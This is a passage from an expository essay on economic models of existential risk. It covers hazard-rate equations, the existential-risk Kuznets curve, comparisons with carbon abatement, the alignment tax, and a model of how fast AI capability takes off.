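- If $\varepsilon < \beta$, the hazard falls to zero exponentially and long-run survival is possible.
- If $\varepsilon = \beta$, it settles at a constant above zero, so a catastrophe eventually happens.
- If $\varepsilon > \beta$, it grows without limit.

The stock of safety ideas grows at the same rate in every case, so accumulation alone does not determine the outcome. The outcome depends on whether a larger economy is safer or more dangerous than a smaller one with the same safety share.

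It could take a very long time to notice which case applies. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, a common benchmark that Aschenbrenner also uses, and both outputs grow by 2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over the next century is 8.7 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 below $\beta$. It is 9.5 percent when the two are equal and 10.5 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 above $\beta$. Yet a society in the first case has a 61 percent chance of surviving forever, while societies in the other two have none unless they raise the share of effort that goes to safety.

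Aschenbrenner thinks $\varepsilon > \beta$ is more likely. World output has grown many times over in the past century, and technological risk has arguably grown too, with new dangers such as nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. Safety's share of output seems to have risen from almost nothing. If risk rose even though safety's share did not fall, the equation implies $\varepsilon > \beta$.

This evidence is weak because Aschenbrenner could not find good data on safety spending, and nobody has a reliable time series for existential risk. The inference also assumes that the exponents stay constant, but safety methods might be weak now and powerful later. Much of the increase in risk came from particular inventions, especially nuclear weapons, which an equation in total consumption can capture only very roughly.

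The explosive case also depends on how risk responds to consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, which exponential growth raises by only a constant amount each year, and a hazard that levels off at a maximum. Neither version includes a stock of safety knowledge. But if either replaced $C^{\varepsilon}$ in Aschenbrenner's equation, exponentially growing safety output would drive the hazard to zero for any $\beta$ above zero, because the consumption term would grow at most linearly.

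Growing capability can overwhelm the exponential form as well. Gan multiplies state risk and transition risk by the same factor:

$$\delta = \left[h(A) + k(A)\frac{dA}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(A)$ is the state hazard per month and $k(A)$ is the transition hazard per unit of capability gained, both before any protection. On the full-speed path, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month in 18 months, an increase of about 255 times. Without safety knowledge it would have reached 5.6, so the stock removes almost four fifths of the final hazard. To bring the hazard back to its starting level by the end, the lab would have to learn about 4.6 times as fast, which it could not do even with all of its compute in safety research.

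The common factor $e^{-S}$ is a simplification. Better containment during training might lower transition risk without making a deployed model safer, whereas better monitoring of users' conversations might make a deployed model safer without lowering transition risk. A lab that slowed down would then need to know which kind of knowledge it was gaining.

In the threshold form, the danger depends on how fast the frontier advances relative to the threshold. If the frontier advances at full speed and the threshold at half that speed, the gap widens every month and the danger never ends, however much knowledge accumulates. There is never any danger if the frontier starts level with the threshold and advances at the same speed. The form of the hazard alone does not determine whether rivals would accept that pace in equilibrium.

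### Knowledge that makes safety cheaper

A developer may also use new knowledge to lower the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money it gives up to make a system safe. If a new method lets a lab do three months' worth of testing in one month, the tax falls, but the model is no safer unless the lab does more testing.

Society can often use the same knowledge either to lower risk or to lower the cost of safety. In the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises with the share of potential consumption that society keeps, raised to a power above 1, and a stock of safety knowledge is easy to add. Suppose the power is 2 and society has to give up half its potential consumption to keep the hazard at some level. If new knowledge halves the hazard, society can keep giving up half and face half the hazard, or it can stay at the old hazard and take all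 the benefit as consumption, giving up only 29 percent.

Some of Gan's compute scenarios hold the safety standard fixed in this way. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator has to guarantee the hazard ceiling without delaying any capability milestone by more than a year. The lab first does only safety research, then follows its usual development path. If the regulator can count on only 69 percent of the calibrated safety yield, the lab has to spend the full year on safety research and then put all its spare compute into safety. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can count on the full yield, 7.5 months of safety research are enough and customers lose 4.1 percent.

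*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates how much safety research can lower the probability of catastrophe for a fixed loss of customer services, worth about two months of the takeoff average. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of the shift early on, lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent for the same loss of services.

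Besides these costs of building the stock, a developer has to pay to apply what it knows. Climate economists have studied the costs of applying knowledge in more detail.

### Carbon abatement as a model

Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, ask how much a society should cut its carbon emissions now and how much later if knowledge makes cuts cheaper. Schwoon and Tol, in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, write out the model's structure. A planner chooses a path of abatement, meaning emission cuts, and must keep the concentration of carbon dioxide below a target from some date on. Each extra cut costs more than the last. Knowledge lowers both the total cost and the cost of the next cut, and it grows according to

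$$\frac{dS}{dt} = aS + k\,\Psi(I, S).$$

The term $aS$ is progress that happens anyway, at rate $a$. The function $\Psi$ gives the knowledge from research spending $I$, and $k$ sets how important this induced progress is. In the learning-by-doing version, abatement replaces research spending, so society gains knowledge from cutting emissions.

When knowledge comes from research, the planner should move some abatement from the present to the future, because research done now makes later cuts cheaper whether or not there are early cuts. When knowledge comes from abatement itself, the effect on timing is ambiguous. Cheaper future cuts are still a reason to wait, but early cuts are needed to make later ones cheaper.

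A small example shows how the two forces work. Suppose a country has to make ten units of cuts over two decades. Cutting $x$ units in one decade costs $x^2/2$, and there is no discounting. Without learning, the country should cut five units in each decade, at a total cost of 25. If research halves the costs of the second decade, the best split is 3.3 units and then 6.7, and the total falls to 16.7 plus the cost of the research. If instead each unit of early cuts takes 10 percent off the original costs of the second decade, the best split is 4.5 and then 5.5, at a total cost of 18.4. The country still postpones some cuts, but far fewer than in the research case. If each early unit lowered later costs by more than the one before, it could be best to make more than half the cuts in the first decade.

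Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2024), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, reach a similar conclusion for a planner with a fixed temperature target. Learning by doing postpones abatement, though less than progress that arrives on its own does. With research, the best path is the same as with progress that arrives on its own, if research costs little relative to output. They also point out that $\phi$ is usually negative in learning-by-doing models, meaning new ideas get harder to find, but positive in most research models. Comparisons between the two kinds of model can therefore confuse the effect of the source of knowledge with the effect of the returns to it.

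In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, induced progress has a very slight effect on the timing of abatement. But it can greatly lower the total cost of meeting a fixed target, and can greatly increase cumulative abatement when the planner weighs costs against climate damage. Schwoon and Tol assume that rapid changes in abatement are expensive, since power stations and buildings last for decades. Under this assumption, learning by doing has a small, perhaps negative, effect on early abatement.

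An alignment tax is like the cost of cutting emissions in some respects. Hazard accumulates over time much as emissions do, so avoiding a given amount later raises the chance of long-run survival as much as avoiding it now. It therefore makes sense to do research early and save the most expensive precautions for the most dangerous systems. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. But if developers learn cheaper safety methods mainly by using expensive ones, they have a reason to use some expensive methods on today's models, even where those models pose little danger.

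The comparison is weaker for correcting mistakes, because governments can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and cut emissions faster if they have fallen behind, while an AI developer cannot measure how much risk it has already taken. After a catastrophe, there may also be nobody left to correct the plan.

Waiting for cheaper safety is also riskier than waiting for cheaper solar panels, because AI safety methods can become obsolete as capability advances. A method of avoiding carbon dioxide emissions will still work in 2050, since a ton of carbon dioxide will be chemically the same as it is today. Because the alignment tax depends on $A$ as well as on $S$, it can rise even while the stock of safety knowledge grows.

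Finally, the planner in Goulder and Mathai's model chooses for everyone, whereas an AI developer faces its alignment tax while competing with others. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose little if its rivals do the same, but it may lose its lead if they don't. New knowledge that cuts the testing time to a week lowers the tax in both cases, but how much the company loses by spending that week still depends on what its rivals do.

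## Growing richer and spending more on safety: the existential-risk Kuznets curve

The planner in Goulder and Mathai's carbon model has to meet a fixed target. Planners can also choose how safe to be, and a rich society will usually choose more safety than a poor one. If this wealth effect is strong enough, the hazard rate rises while a society is getting rich and falls once it is rich. Aschenbrenner calls this path an existential-risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. (Simon Kuznets drew the original curve for income inequality.)

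The curve gives a second reason, besides the growth of safety knowledge, for danger to fall over time. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft combines the two, but later versions of the model produce the curve without a stock of safety knowledge.

### From pollution to survival

In a 1998 paper, the economist Nancy Stokey asked whether environmental damage must limit growth. People in her model can give up some output to reduce pollution. While they are poor, they give up nothing, and damage grows along with the economy. At some level of income, cleaner production becomes worth the lost output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that damage in this model rises exponentially until that point, then falls sharply.

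Whether damage falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Economists measure this with $\gamma$, where doubling consumption divides the value of one more dollar by $2^{\gamma}$. That value falls by half at $\gamma = 1$ and by three quarters at $\gamma = 2$. Stokey's damage curve turns downward if $\gamma$ is above 1.

Pollution in her model makes each year less pleasant, whereas an existential catastrophe removes all later years. The argument therefore needs a value for being alive. Charles Jones used one in "Life and Growth" (2016), building on earlier work with Robert Hall. In the more detailed of the paper's models, people can buy goods that lower their own risk of dying, and scientists choose between lifesaving ideas and ideas that raise consumption. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption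 within a year. It can then be best for the economy to grow more slowly than it could.

Jones also has a simpler model, which he compares to Russian roulette. Each proportional increase in consumption carries the same small risk of catastrophe, and stopping is perfectly safe. If $\pi$ is the cumulative hazard per unit of growth in the logarithm of consumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of the model has society stop once consumption reaches

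$$\left(\frac{\pi+\gamma-1}{\pi}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$$

times the level at which life is only just worth living. Take $\pi = 0.01$, so that each doubling of consumption brings a risk of about 0.7 percent. With $\gamma = 2$, society stops at 101 times that level, and with $\gamma = 1.5$ at 2,601 times. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it never stops, and the catastrophe eventually happens.

In both Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models, a society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes as a "pivot to safety". But Aschenbrenner changed two of Jones's assumptions. First, the risk of dying in Jones's richer model depends only on spending to prevent death, while in Aschenbrenner's, consumption itself creates danger, through the equation $\delta = \bar\delta\,C^{\varepsilon}H^{-\beta}$ from the previous section.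 Second, the danger depends on total consumption $C$ and total safety output $H$, not on amounts per person, because the risk of an engineered pathogen escaping depends on how much hazardous work is done worldwide. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, a bigger population makes the world more dangerous even if living standards stay the same.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with the value of life. Aschenbrenner divides the value of a year of life by a year's consumption $c$, which gives

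$$\bar{u}\,c^{\gamma-1}-\frac{1}{\gamma-1},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is a constant. Suppose people consume $20,000 a year and value a year of life at $80,000, so the ratio is 4. If $\gamma = 1.5$ and consumption quadruples, the ratio rises to 10, and a year of life is now worth $800,000. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the ratio falls from 4 to 3. People would still pay more dollars for safety than before, but a smaller share of what they have.

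A planner then decides how many workers should make safety goods. Write $w$ for their share of all workers and $V$ for the value of humanity's whole future, discounted and measured in years of current consumption. At the optimum,

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{\beta\,\delta V}{1-\varepsilon\,\delta V}.$$

The product $\delta V$ is what society expects to lose each year to the risk of catastrophe. The numerator is the benefit of a little more safety output, and the denominator is the benefit of a little more consumption minus the harm from the danger it adds. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the planner assigns about 5 percent of workers to safety when the expected loss is 0.16 years of consumption, 10 percent when it is 0.33, and 75 percent when it is 2. At 2.5, which is $1/\varepsilon$, more consumption would do as much harm as good, so the planner never lets the expected loss exceed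 that level.

This ceiling eventually forces the hazard down. When $\gamma$ is above 1, $V$ keeps growing as people get richer, and in the long run it grows in proportion to $c^{\gamma-1}$. Since $\delta V$ cannot grow past $1/\varepsilon$, the hazard has to shrink in proportion to $c^{-(\gamma-1)}$. With $\gamma = 1.5$, each quadrupling of consumption per person halves the hazard.

Scientists move into safety too, and the stock of safety ideas comes to grow faster than the stock of consumption ideas. But this accumulation alone is not enough to contain the hazard when $\varepsilon$ is above $\beta$. In the long run, the safety stock grows at $\lambda n/(1-\phi)$, the same rate as when society keeps constant shares of workers and scientists in safety, and the previous section showed that the hazard explodes in that case.

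The difference comes from consumption growth. Suppose population grows by 1 percent a year and $\alpha\lambda/(1-\phi)$, the ratio that sets long-run growth per person, is 1. With constant shares, consumption and safety output per person both grow by 1 percent a year, and the hazard rises by 0.2 percent a year. On the optimal path with $\gamma = 1.5$, safety output per person also grows by 1 percent, but consumption per person grows by only 0.22 percent, and the hazard falls by 0.11 percent a year. The share of workers who make consumption goods halves about every 180 years. The optimal path has a larger stock of safety ideas at any late date, since more scientists have worked on safety, but the hazard keeps falling because society holds back consumption.

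### Three outcomes when consumption is the stronger force

If $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$, the hazard falls to zero even with constant shares. In the harder case, which Aschenbrenner considers more likely, $\varepsilon$ is above $\beta$ and the outcome depends on $\gamma$ and on how productive research is.

| Preferences | Productivity of research | Hazard rate on the best path | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
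| $\gamma > 1$ | $\frac{\varepsilon-\beta}{\beta} < \frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi}$ | Falls to zero exponentially | Possible |
| $\gamma \le 1$ | $\frac{\varepsilon-\beta}{\beta} < \frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi}$ | Settles at a positive constant (at exactly 1, falls too slowly) | Impossible |
| Any | $\frac{\varepsilon-\beta}{\beta} > \frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi}$ | No acceptable path keeps it down | Impossible |

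In the second case, society still moves workers and scientists into safety because the growing economy keeps pushing the hazard up, but it moves fewer than survival requires. When $\gamma$ is below 1, extra consumption stays attractive enough that society accepts a fixed yearly risk of losing everything in order to get it.

The third case does not depend on preferences. Even if society freezes consumption per person and puts nearly everyone to work on safety, population growth still raises the hazard at the rate $(\varepsilon-\beta)n$, while safety ideas lower it at the rate $\beta n\,\alpha\lambda/(1-\phi)$. If the first rate is higher, safety research can never stop the hazard from rising.

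If $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1/4$, then $(\varepsilon-\beta)/\beta = 1$. Jones and Romer's plausible range for $\alpha\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is 1/2 to 2. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the hazard falls by 0.25 percent a year if the value is 2, but rises by 0.125 percent a year if it is 1/2, in which case catastrophe is certain whatever society does.

Society could contain the risk by letting consumption fall, but Aschenbrenner notes that life would eventually become so miserable that extinction would be preferable. Halting population growth would not be enough. With a fixed population and constant consumption, the survival condition from the previous section, $\eta > 1-\phi$, requires $\alpha\beta/(1-\phi)$ to exceed 1. With $\beta = 1/4$, $\lambda = 1$ and research productivity at the bottom of the range, this expression equals only 1/8.

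Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case surprisingly possible. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/2, the bottom of the range, any $\beta$ below 1/3 produces it. Nobody has measured either exponent, so this is mainly a warning about how much the more optimistic result depends on assumptions.

There is more evidence on $\gamma$. Studies of asset prices, of how much people work, and of how they spread consumption over time mostly put it above 1. But these studies are based on choices at today's incomes, whereas the theorem assumes that $\gamma$ stays above 1 however rich people become. This is a strong assumption because it puts a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and a year of life worth four years' consumption, people already enjoy two thirds of the highest utility that any amount of consumption could give them. Someone who expects advanced AI to make life many times better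 than it is now should doubt that $\gamma$ stays at 1.5.

### Workers first, scientists later

Aschenbrenner simulates the first case with $\gamma = 1.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.3$, population growth of 1 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. These values make $(\varepsilon-\beta)/\beta$ equal to 1/3, which satisfies the condition even at the lowest research productivity in Jones and Romer's range. He sets the remaining parameters so that one year on the path resembles the present. In that year, the hazard is about 0.1 percent, a year of life is worth four years' consumption, consumption per person grows by about 1 percent a year, and about 95 percent of workers make consumption goods.

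The hazard starts low, is still rising today, and peaks later before declining exponentially. The probability of surviving from today onward is 19.3 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.65. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year would reach the same total in about 1,650 years. Aschenbrenner stresses that the survival probability depends on the hazard assumed for today. If the whole curve were half as high, the probability would be 44 percent, and if it were twice as high, 4 percent.

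As people grow richer, workers move into safety well before scientists do. A worker who makes safety goods lowers the hazard immediately, while a scientist's ideas must first accumulate, and workers must then put them to use. Early growth in safety output therefore comes from more workers applying existing safety ideas, not from a surge in safety research. The stock of safety ideas begins to grow faster only later.

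The simulation covers 1,600 years, and the few centuries around the present would probably show only rising risk. This makes the model's prediction very hard to test, because a century of rising risk is also what one would expect if risk were going to rise forever. Aschenbrenner also infers that rising risk over the past century need not mean anything has gone wrong, since an impatient public with a perfect government might have chosen it.

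Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper again finds that risk rises and then falls for moderate parameter values. By 2024, Philip Trammell had joined as co-author and the model had changed a great deal.

### The same curve without a stock

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology grow at a constant rate $g$ and remove the choice between kinds of research. Technology $A$ is now the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the share $x$ of it that people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

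$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{a}x^{b}, \qquad b>a>0, \quad b>1 .$$

(In the paper, the exponents are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which have other meanings here.) More advanced technology is more dangerous at any given $x$, and a lower $x$ makes technology at any level safer.

At first, $x$ stays at 1. The future isn't yet valuable enough, nor consumption plentiful enough, to justify any sacrifice, so the hazard rises at the rate $ag$. After a certain date, the planner lowers $x$ year by year, balancing two quantities. One is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, which is $C^{1-\gamma}$. The other is the harm that the increase does, $b\,\delta\,v$, where $v$ is the value of the future in units of utility. This gives

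$$\delta=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{b\,v}.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does $v$. The hazard then falls in proportion to $C^{-(\gamma-1)}$, as in the 2019 draft, and survival is possible. If $\gamma$ is below 1, $v$ grows as fast as $C^{1-\gamma}$ and the hazard levels off. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like $1/t$, but its total over time is still infinite.

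Trammell and Aschenbrenner run an example with $\gamma = 1.5$, $a = 1$, $b = 2$, and technology growth and a discount rate of 2 percent each. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and grows by 2 percent a year for about 25 more years. In the long run, it falls by 0.4 percent a year while consumption grows by 0.8 percent. The chance of survival from today onward is about 65 percent. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 instead, the hazard would settle at 0.5 percent a year, which leaves a 61 percent chance of surviving each century and no chance of surviving forever.

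Both simulations start from the same hazard today, but the later simulation's exponents were chosen partly to make the turn clear on a graph. The gap between 65 percent and the draft's 19.3 percent therefore doesn't reflect a new finding about the world.

In this equation, as in Stokey's, the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, whereas in reality the hazard and safety spending both seem to have risen over the last century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fix this by making the first small amount of safety spending extremely effective, so that some is always worthwhile. The curve then turns smoothly, and its long-run behaviour is the same. They also try a version in which safety comes from redundant safeguards that must all fail for a catastrophe to happen. In that version, the hazard eventually falls at the rate $(\gamma-1)g$, or 1 percent a year with the numbers above.

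None of these versions contains a stock of safety knowledge, so the curve does not depend on such knowledge accumulating. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner again attribute the curve to growing wealth.

Removing the stock did put more weight on another assumption, however. Since $x = C/A$, the hazard equation can also take the form

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{a-b}\,C^{b}.$$

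As long as $b$ exceeds $a$, a society that keeps its consumption constant and puts all its new productive capacity into safety becomes safer every year. If the two exponents were equal, the hazard would depend on consumption alone and no advance in technology could lower it. The condition $b > a$ plays the same role as productive safety research in the 2019 draft. It amounts to assuming that money can buy safety. This seems reasonable for laboratory containment, since a richer country can buy better ventilation and employ more inspectors. It is much less clear for an AI system that nobody knows how to control, because the money would first have to produce the knowledge needed to control it.

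In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the draft, Aschenbrenner (writing as leopold, 2019) made the related point that safety spending might bring only a temporary gain, or it might pay for research that makes society permanently safer.

### Whether consumption is the source of the danger

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper wrongly treats consumption as the source of existential risk. Burning more fuel worsens climate change, but the people most worried about extinction fear engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI, which come from what people know how to build. A society that consumed very little could still release a lethal virus. If he is right, moving workers out of the consumption sector might do little to reduce the risk.

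A commenter on leopold's post offered one defence, that ideas do no harm until somebody acts on them. The commenter's example was synthetic biology, which is safe enough to understand but may not be safe when many laboratories are making exotic organisms. The commenter conceded that AI could be different, since the damage might be done once people know how to build a certain kind of system, whether they build one copy or a hundred.

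Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model avoids Thorstad's criticism. In it, the hazard rises directly with the level of technology, and the sacrifice can be a ban on a dangerous process as well as lower consumption. They also account for transition risk by adding a factor for the speed of technological progress, with its own exponent $\zeta$. If technology grows at a constant rate, the planner's problem is the same as before with $a+\zeta$ in place of $a$, so the curve still appears if $b$ exceeds $a+\zeta$.

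This answers the part of the objection about the source of danger. The model still assumes that giving up consumption reduces the danger from every technology by the same proportion, and that giving up nearly all consumption would remove nearly all the danger. A ban works that way only if people obey it. Some safety technologies are also dangerous, since a system that can steer an asteroid away from Earth could steer one toward it.

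### Whether there is time to get rich

Growing rich takes a long time compared with most forecast timelines for advanced AI. Another commenter under leopold's post asked why the graphs run for centuries when people who worry about AI usually think in decades. The reply was that faster growth would compress the curve, but that if the decisive event arrives within 50 to 100 years, the safe part of the curve may never come.

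Gan's 18-month takeoff shows how wide the mismatch can be. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, it rises by 3 percent over the takeoff period. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the value of a year of life rises from 4 to 4.09 times a year's consumption, which would hardly change how much people want to spend on safety. AI might make people much richer within those 18 months, but to help, the wealth would have to arrive before the danger, and governments would have to act on it within weeks.

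*The Economics of p(doom)* calls for stronger safeguards to prevent irreversible harm from advanced AI. In Aschenbrenner's model, the planner can always move more workers into safety work next year, because only the catastrophe itself is irreversible. If handing control to an AI is also irreversible, people can't undo that choice after they grow rich, even if they would then choose differently.

Wealth may not be the main obstacle to safety spending. Jones (2025) calculates that people in rich countries could justify spending far more on safety at their current incomes.

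### Whether anybody is the planner

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about catastrophic risk, made the most damaging criticism of the 2019 draft. A forum user called Buck quoted it under leopold's post in November 2020. Shulman argues that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by all of humanity, which assumes away nearly the whole problem. A world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear weapons, would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak, and would not pressure AI companies to put everyone else at risk. In reality, even the largest country bears only a fraction of the harm it might cause. Countries also spend on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that fear does not fade as they get richer.

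Aschenbrenner had conceded part of this in the draft, noting that reducing existential risk is a global public good and that the curve therefore shouldn't be read as a prediction of what a particular country will do. He defends the optimal path as the ideal that institutions will probably aim for over the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise warn that their results on policy assume that policy is optimal.

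One of their appendices suggests that actual policy is very far from this ideal. It uses an estimate by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That spending is about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption, and it would remove over 5 percent of the risk. In the policy model, this implies an exponent $b$ of about 87, not 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to argue that safety spending has diminishing returns, and the exponent may well be lower for larger sacrifices. But if it held and the other numbers in their example stayed the same, an optimal planner today would give up about 3 percent of consumption and remove more than 90 percent of the hazard. Toby Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million specifically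 on existential risk in 2020, or a little over a millionth of its consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low, because it leaves out regulation and spending with other main purposes. Actual spending would have to be 20,000 times Ord's estimate to match the planner's.

Shulman's criticism combines two problems, and wealth affects them differently. The first is that each country ignores the harm it does to others. Suppose ten equal countries each cause a tenth of the hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example and care only about their own people. Each counts only a tenth of the benefit of its own restraint. If they value the future as much as the single planner did, they start to make sacrifices about 77 years later than the planner would, and from then on the hazard is about six times what the planner would have allowed. The hazard still follows a Kuznets curve,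 falling by 0.4 percent a year in the long run, but the chance of survival drops from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent.

The second problem is fear of rivals, which growing richer may do nothing to solve. Suppose a weapons programme adds one percentage point to the chance that everybody dies and takes three points off the chance that a rival conquers the country. If the country's leaders think conquest is half as bad as extinction, they value the protection from conquest as much as a 1.5-point cut in the risk of extinction, which outweighs the one point the programme adds. Growing richer makes survival and independence more valuable in the same proportion, so the country goes ahead at any income.

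A race only for more consumption would be different. Suppose a team is sure to win and double its consumption forever, but racing adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the team would want to race until it was about one and a half times as rich as people in the simulations are today. If winning instead raised its consumption tenfold, it would keep racing until it was nearly six times as rich as they are. Such a race can end because everyone has become rich enough, even if safety knowledge has not improved and the rivals have reached no agreement.

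The race to build advanced AI probably includes both motives. Several of the people leading it already have billions of dollars. If $\gamma$ is 1.5 for them too, more consumption is worth almost nothing to them, and whatever keeps them racing is unlikely to disappear as the rest of the world gets richer.

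## When slower development gives safety knowledge time to help

Even for a developer with no rivals, slower development does not always lower the total risk of catastrophe. The effect depends largely on whether safety knowledge grows as time passes or as technology advances.

### If danger depends only on technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their 2024 paper with a model in which the hazard rate depends on the level of technology $A$ and nothing else. Higher levels may be more dangerous or less, because new technology includes vaccines as well as pathogens. Technology passes through each level once, and the faster it moves, the less time the world spends there. Cumulative hazard is therefore a sum over levels as well as over dates:

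$$H=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA .$$

Speed appears only in the denominator, so doubling the speed through some range of technology halves the hazard from that range and leaves the rest unchanged. Going faster therefore can't raise the total. If the total is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way, but a permanent one might make survival possible. For example, if the hazard at technology level $A$ is $1/A$, the total is infinite when technology grows by the same amount each year and finite when it grows by the same percentage.

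Stopping is the worst choice in this model because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

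An acceleration can look dangerous at first because it brings forward any rise in the hazard rate. In the simulation with a 65 percent chance of survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have technology jump ahead ten years today. The hazard rate rises at once, but the world skips a decade of danger, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. A lasting slowdown can do far more harm. With the same parameters, if technology grew only as a power of time, survival would be possible only if that power were above 5.

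Transition risk weakens the result. With the previous section's exponent $\zeta$ on the speed of progress, the hazard from crossing a given level is proportional to speed raised to the power $\zeta-1$. At $\zeta=1$, speed has no effect on the total hazard. Doubling the speed raises the hazard per level by 41 percent at $\zeta=1.5$ and lowers it by 29 percent at $\zeta=0.5$. Halting permanently always removes transition risk, because the world never reaches the later levels.

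Faster development looks better again when the planner responds well to danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, once the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk for any $\zeta$ below 5. They warn that this figure reflects the convenient assumption that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens fits that assumption, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own.

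Their December 2025 revision concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

### If safety improves with time

The acceleration result requires everything that affects danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

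$$\delta = A\,(1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A=(1+t)^k .$$

Higher technology is always more dangerous here, and $k$ sets how quickly it grows. At $k=0.5$ the cumulative hazard is

$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{-1.5}\,dt = 2,$$

and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent. At $k=1.5$ the integrand is $(1+t)^{-0.5}$, the integral is infinite, and survival is impossible. The dividing line is $k=1$. If technology never advances at all, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent, so stopping is now the safest choice.

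The fast path eventually reaches higher levels of technology, but it can be more dangerous even when the two paths are compared at the same level. By the time technology has grown tenfold, the fast path has accumulated a hazard of 2.3 and the slow path 1.8, even though the slow path took more than twenty times as long. When technology has only doubled, the slow path has the higher accumulated hazard, 1.0 against 0.5, because it spends longer at the early levels, when safety is poor. But it is much better protected when it reaches the later levels.

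In terms of the safety-knowledge stock, the counterexample sets $S = 2\ln(1+t)$. A fixed number of researchers would produce this much protection under the power form if, for example, $\phi=0.5$ and $\eta=1$. If $S$ depended only on $A$, $e^{-S}$ would be part of $\delta(A)$, and the acceleration result would hold in full.

Real safety research probably requires both time to find out why a method fails and capable models to try it on. A slowdown gives researchers more time but delays those models.

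### A model of an AI takeoff

Gan's takeoff model combines these forces. One lab advances from $A=0$ to $A=1$ over the takeoff period. At full speed, the lab uses half of its compute $K$ for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for serving customers.

Capability grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=p(A)\sqrt{zK},$$

where $z$ is the share of compute in capability research and $p(A)$ is the research productivity of a model at level $A$. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. But better models speed up research, and $p(A)$ rises tenfold between the start and the end. Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, so research ends up running about 28 times as fast as it began.

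Safety knowledge grows at a steady yield, so that $S=\sigma t$. With $h(A)$ for state risk and $k(A)$ for transition risk, as before, the hazard adds up over capability levels to

$$H=\int_0^1\left[\frac{h(A)}{dA/dt}+k(A)\right]e^{-\sigma t(A)}\,dA,$$

where $t(A)$ is the date at which the lab reaches level $A$. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, going slower raises the state-risk term. It leaves the transition-risk term alone. But it also makes every $t(A)$ later, so the lab arrives at each level with more knowledge.

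Which effect is larger depends on where the danger is. Suppose two developers each cross 12 capability levels at a steady pace, one in 12 months and the other in 24. Both accumulate safety knowledge at Gan's rate, starting with none.

| Source of danger | Cumulative hazard, 12 months | Cumulative hazard, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 1 percent a month at every level | 0.075 | 0.101 |
| Transition risk of 0.01 per level | 0.075 | 0.051 |
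| State risk that starts at 0.01 percent a month and doubles with each level | 0.240 | 0.199 |

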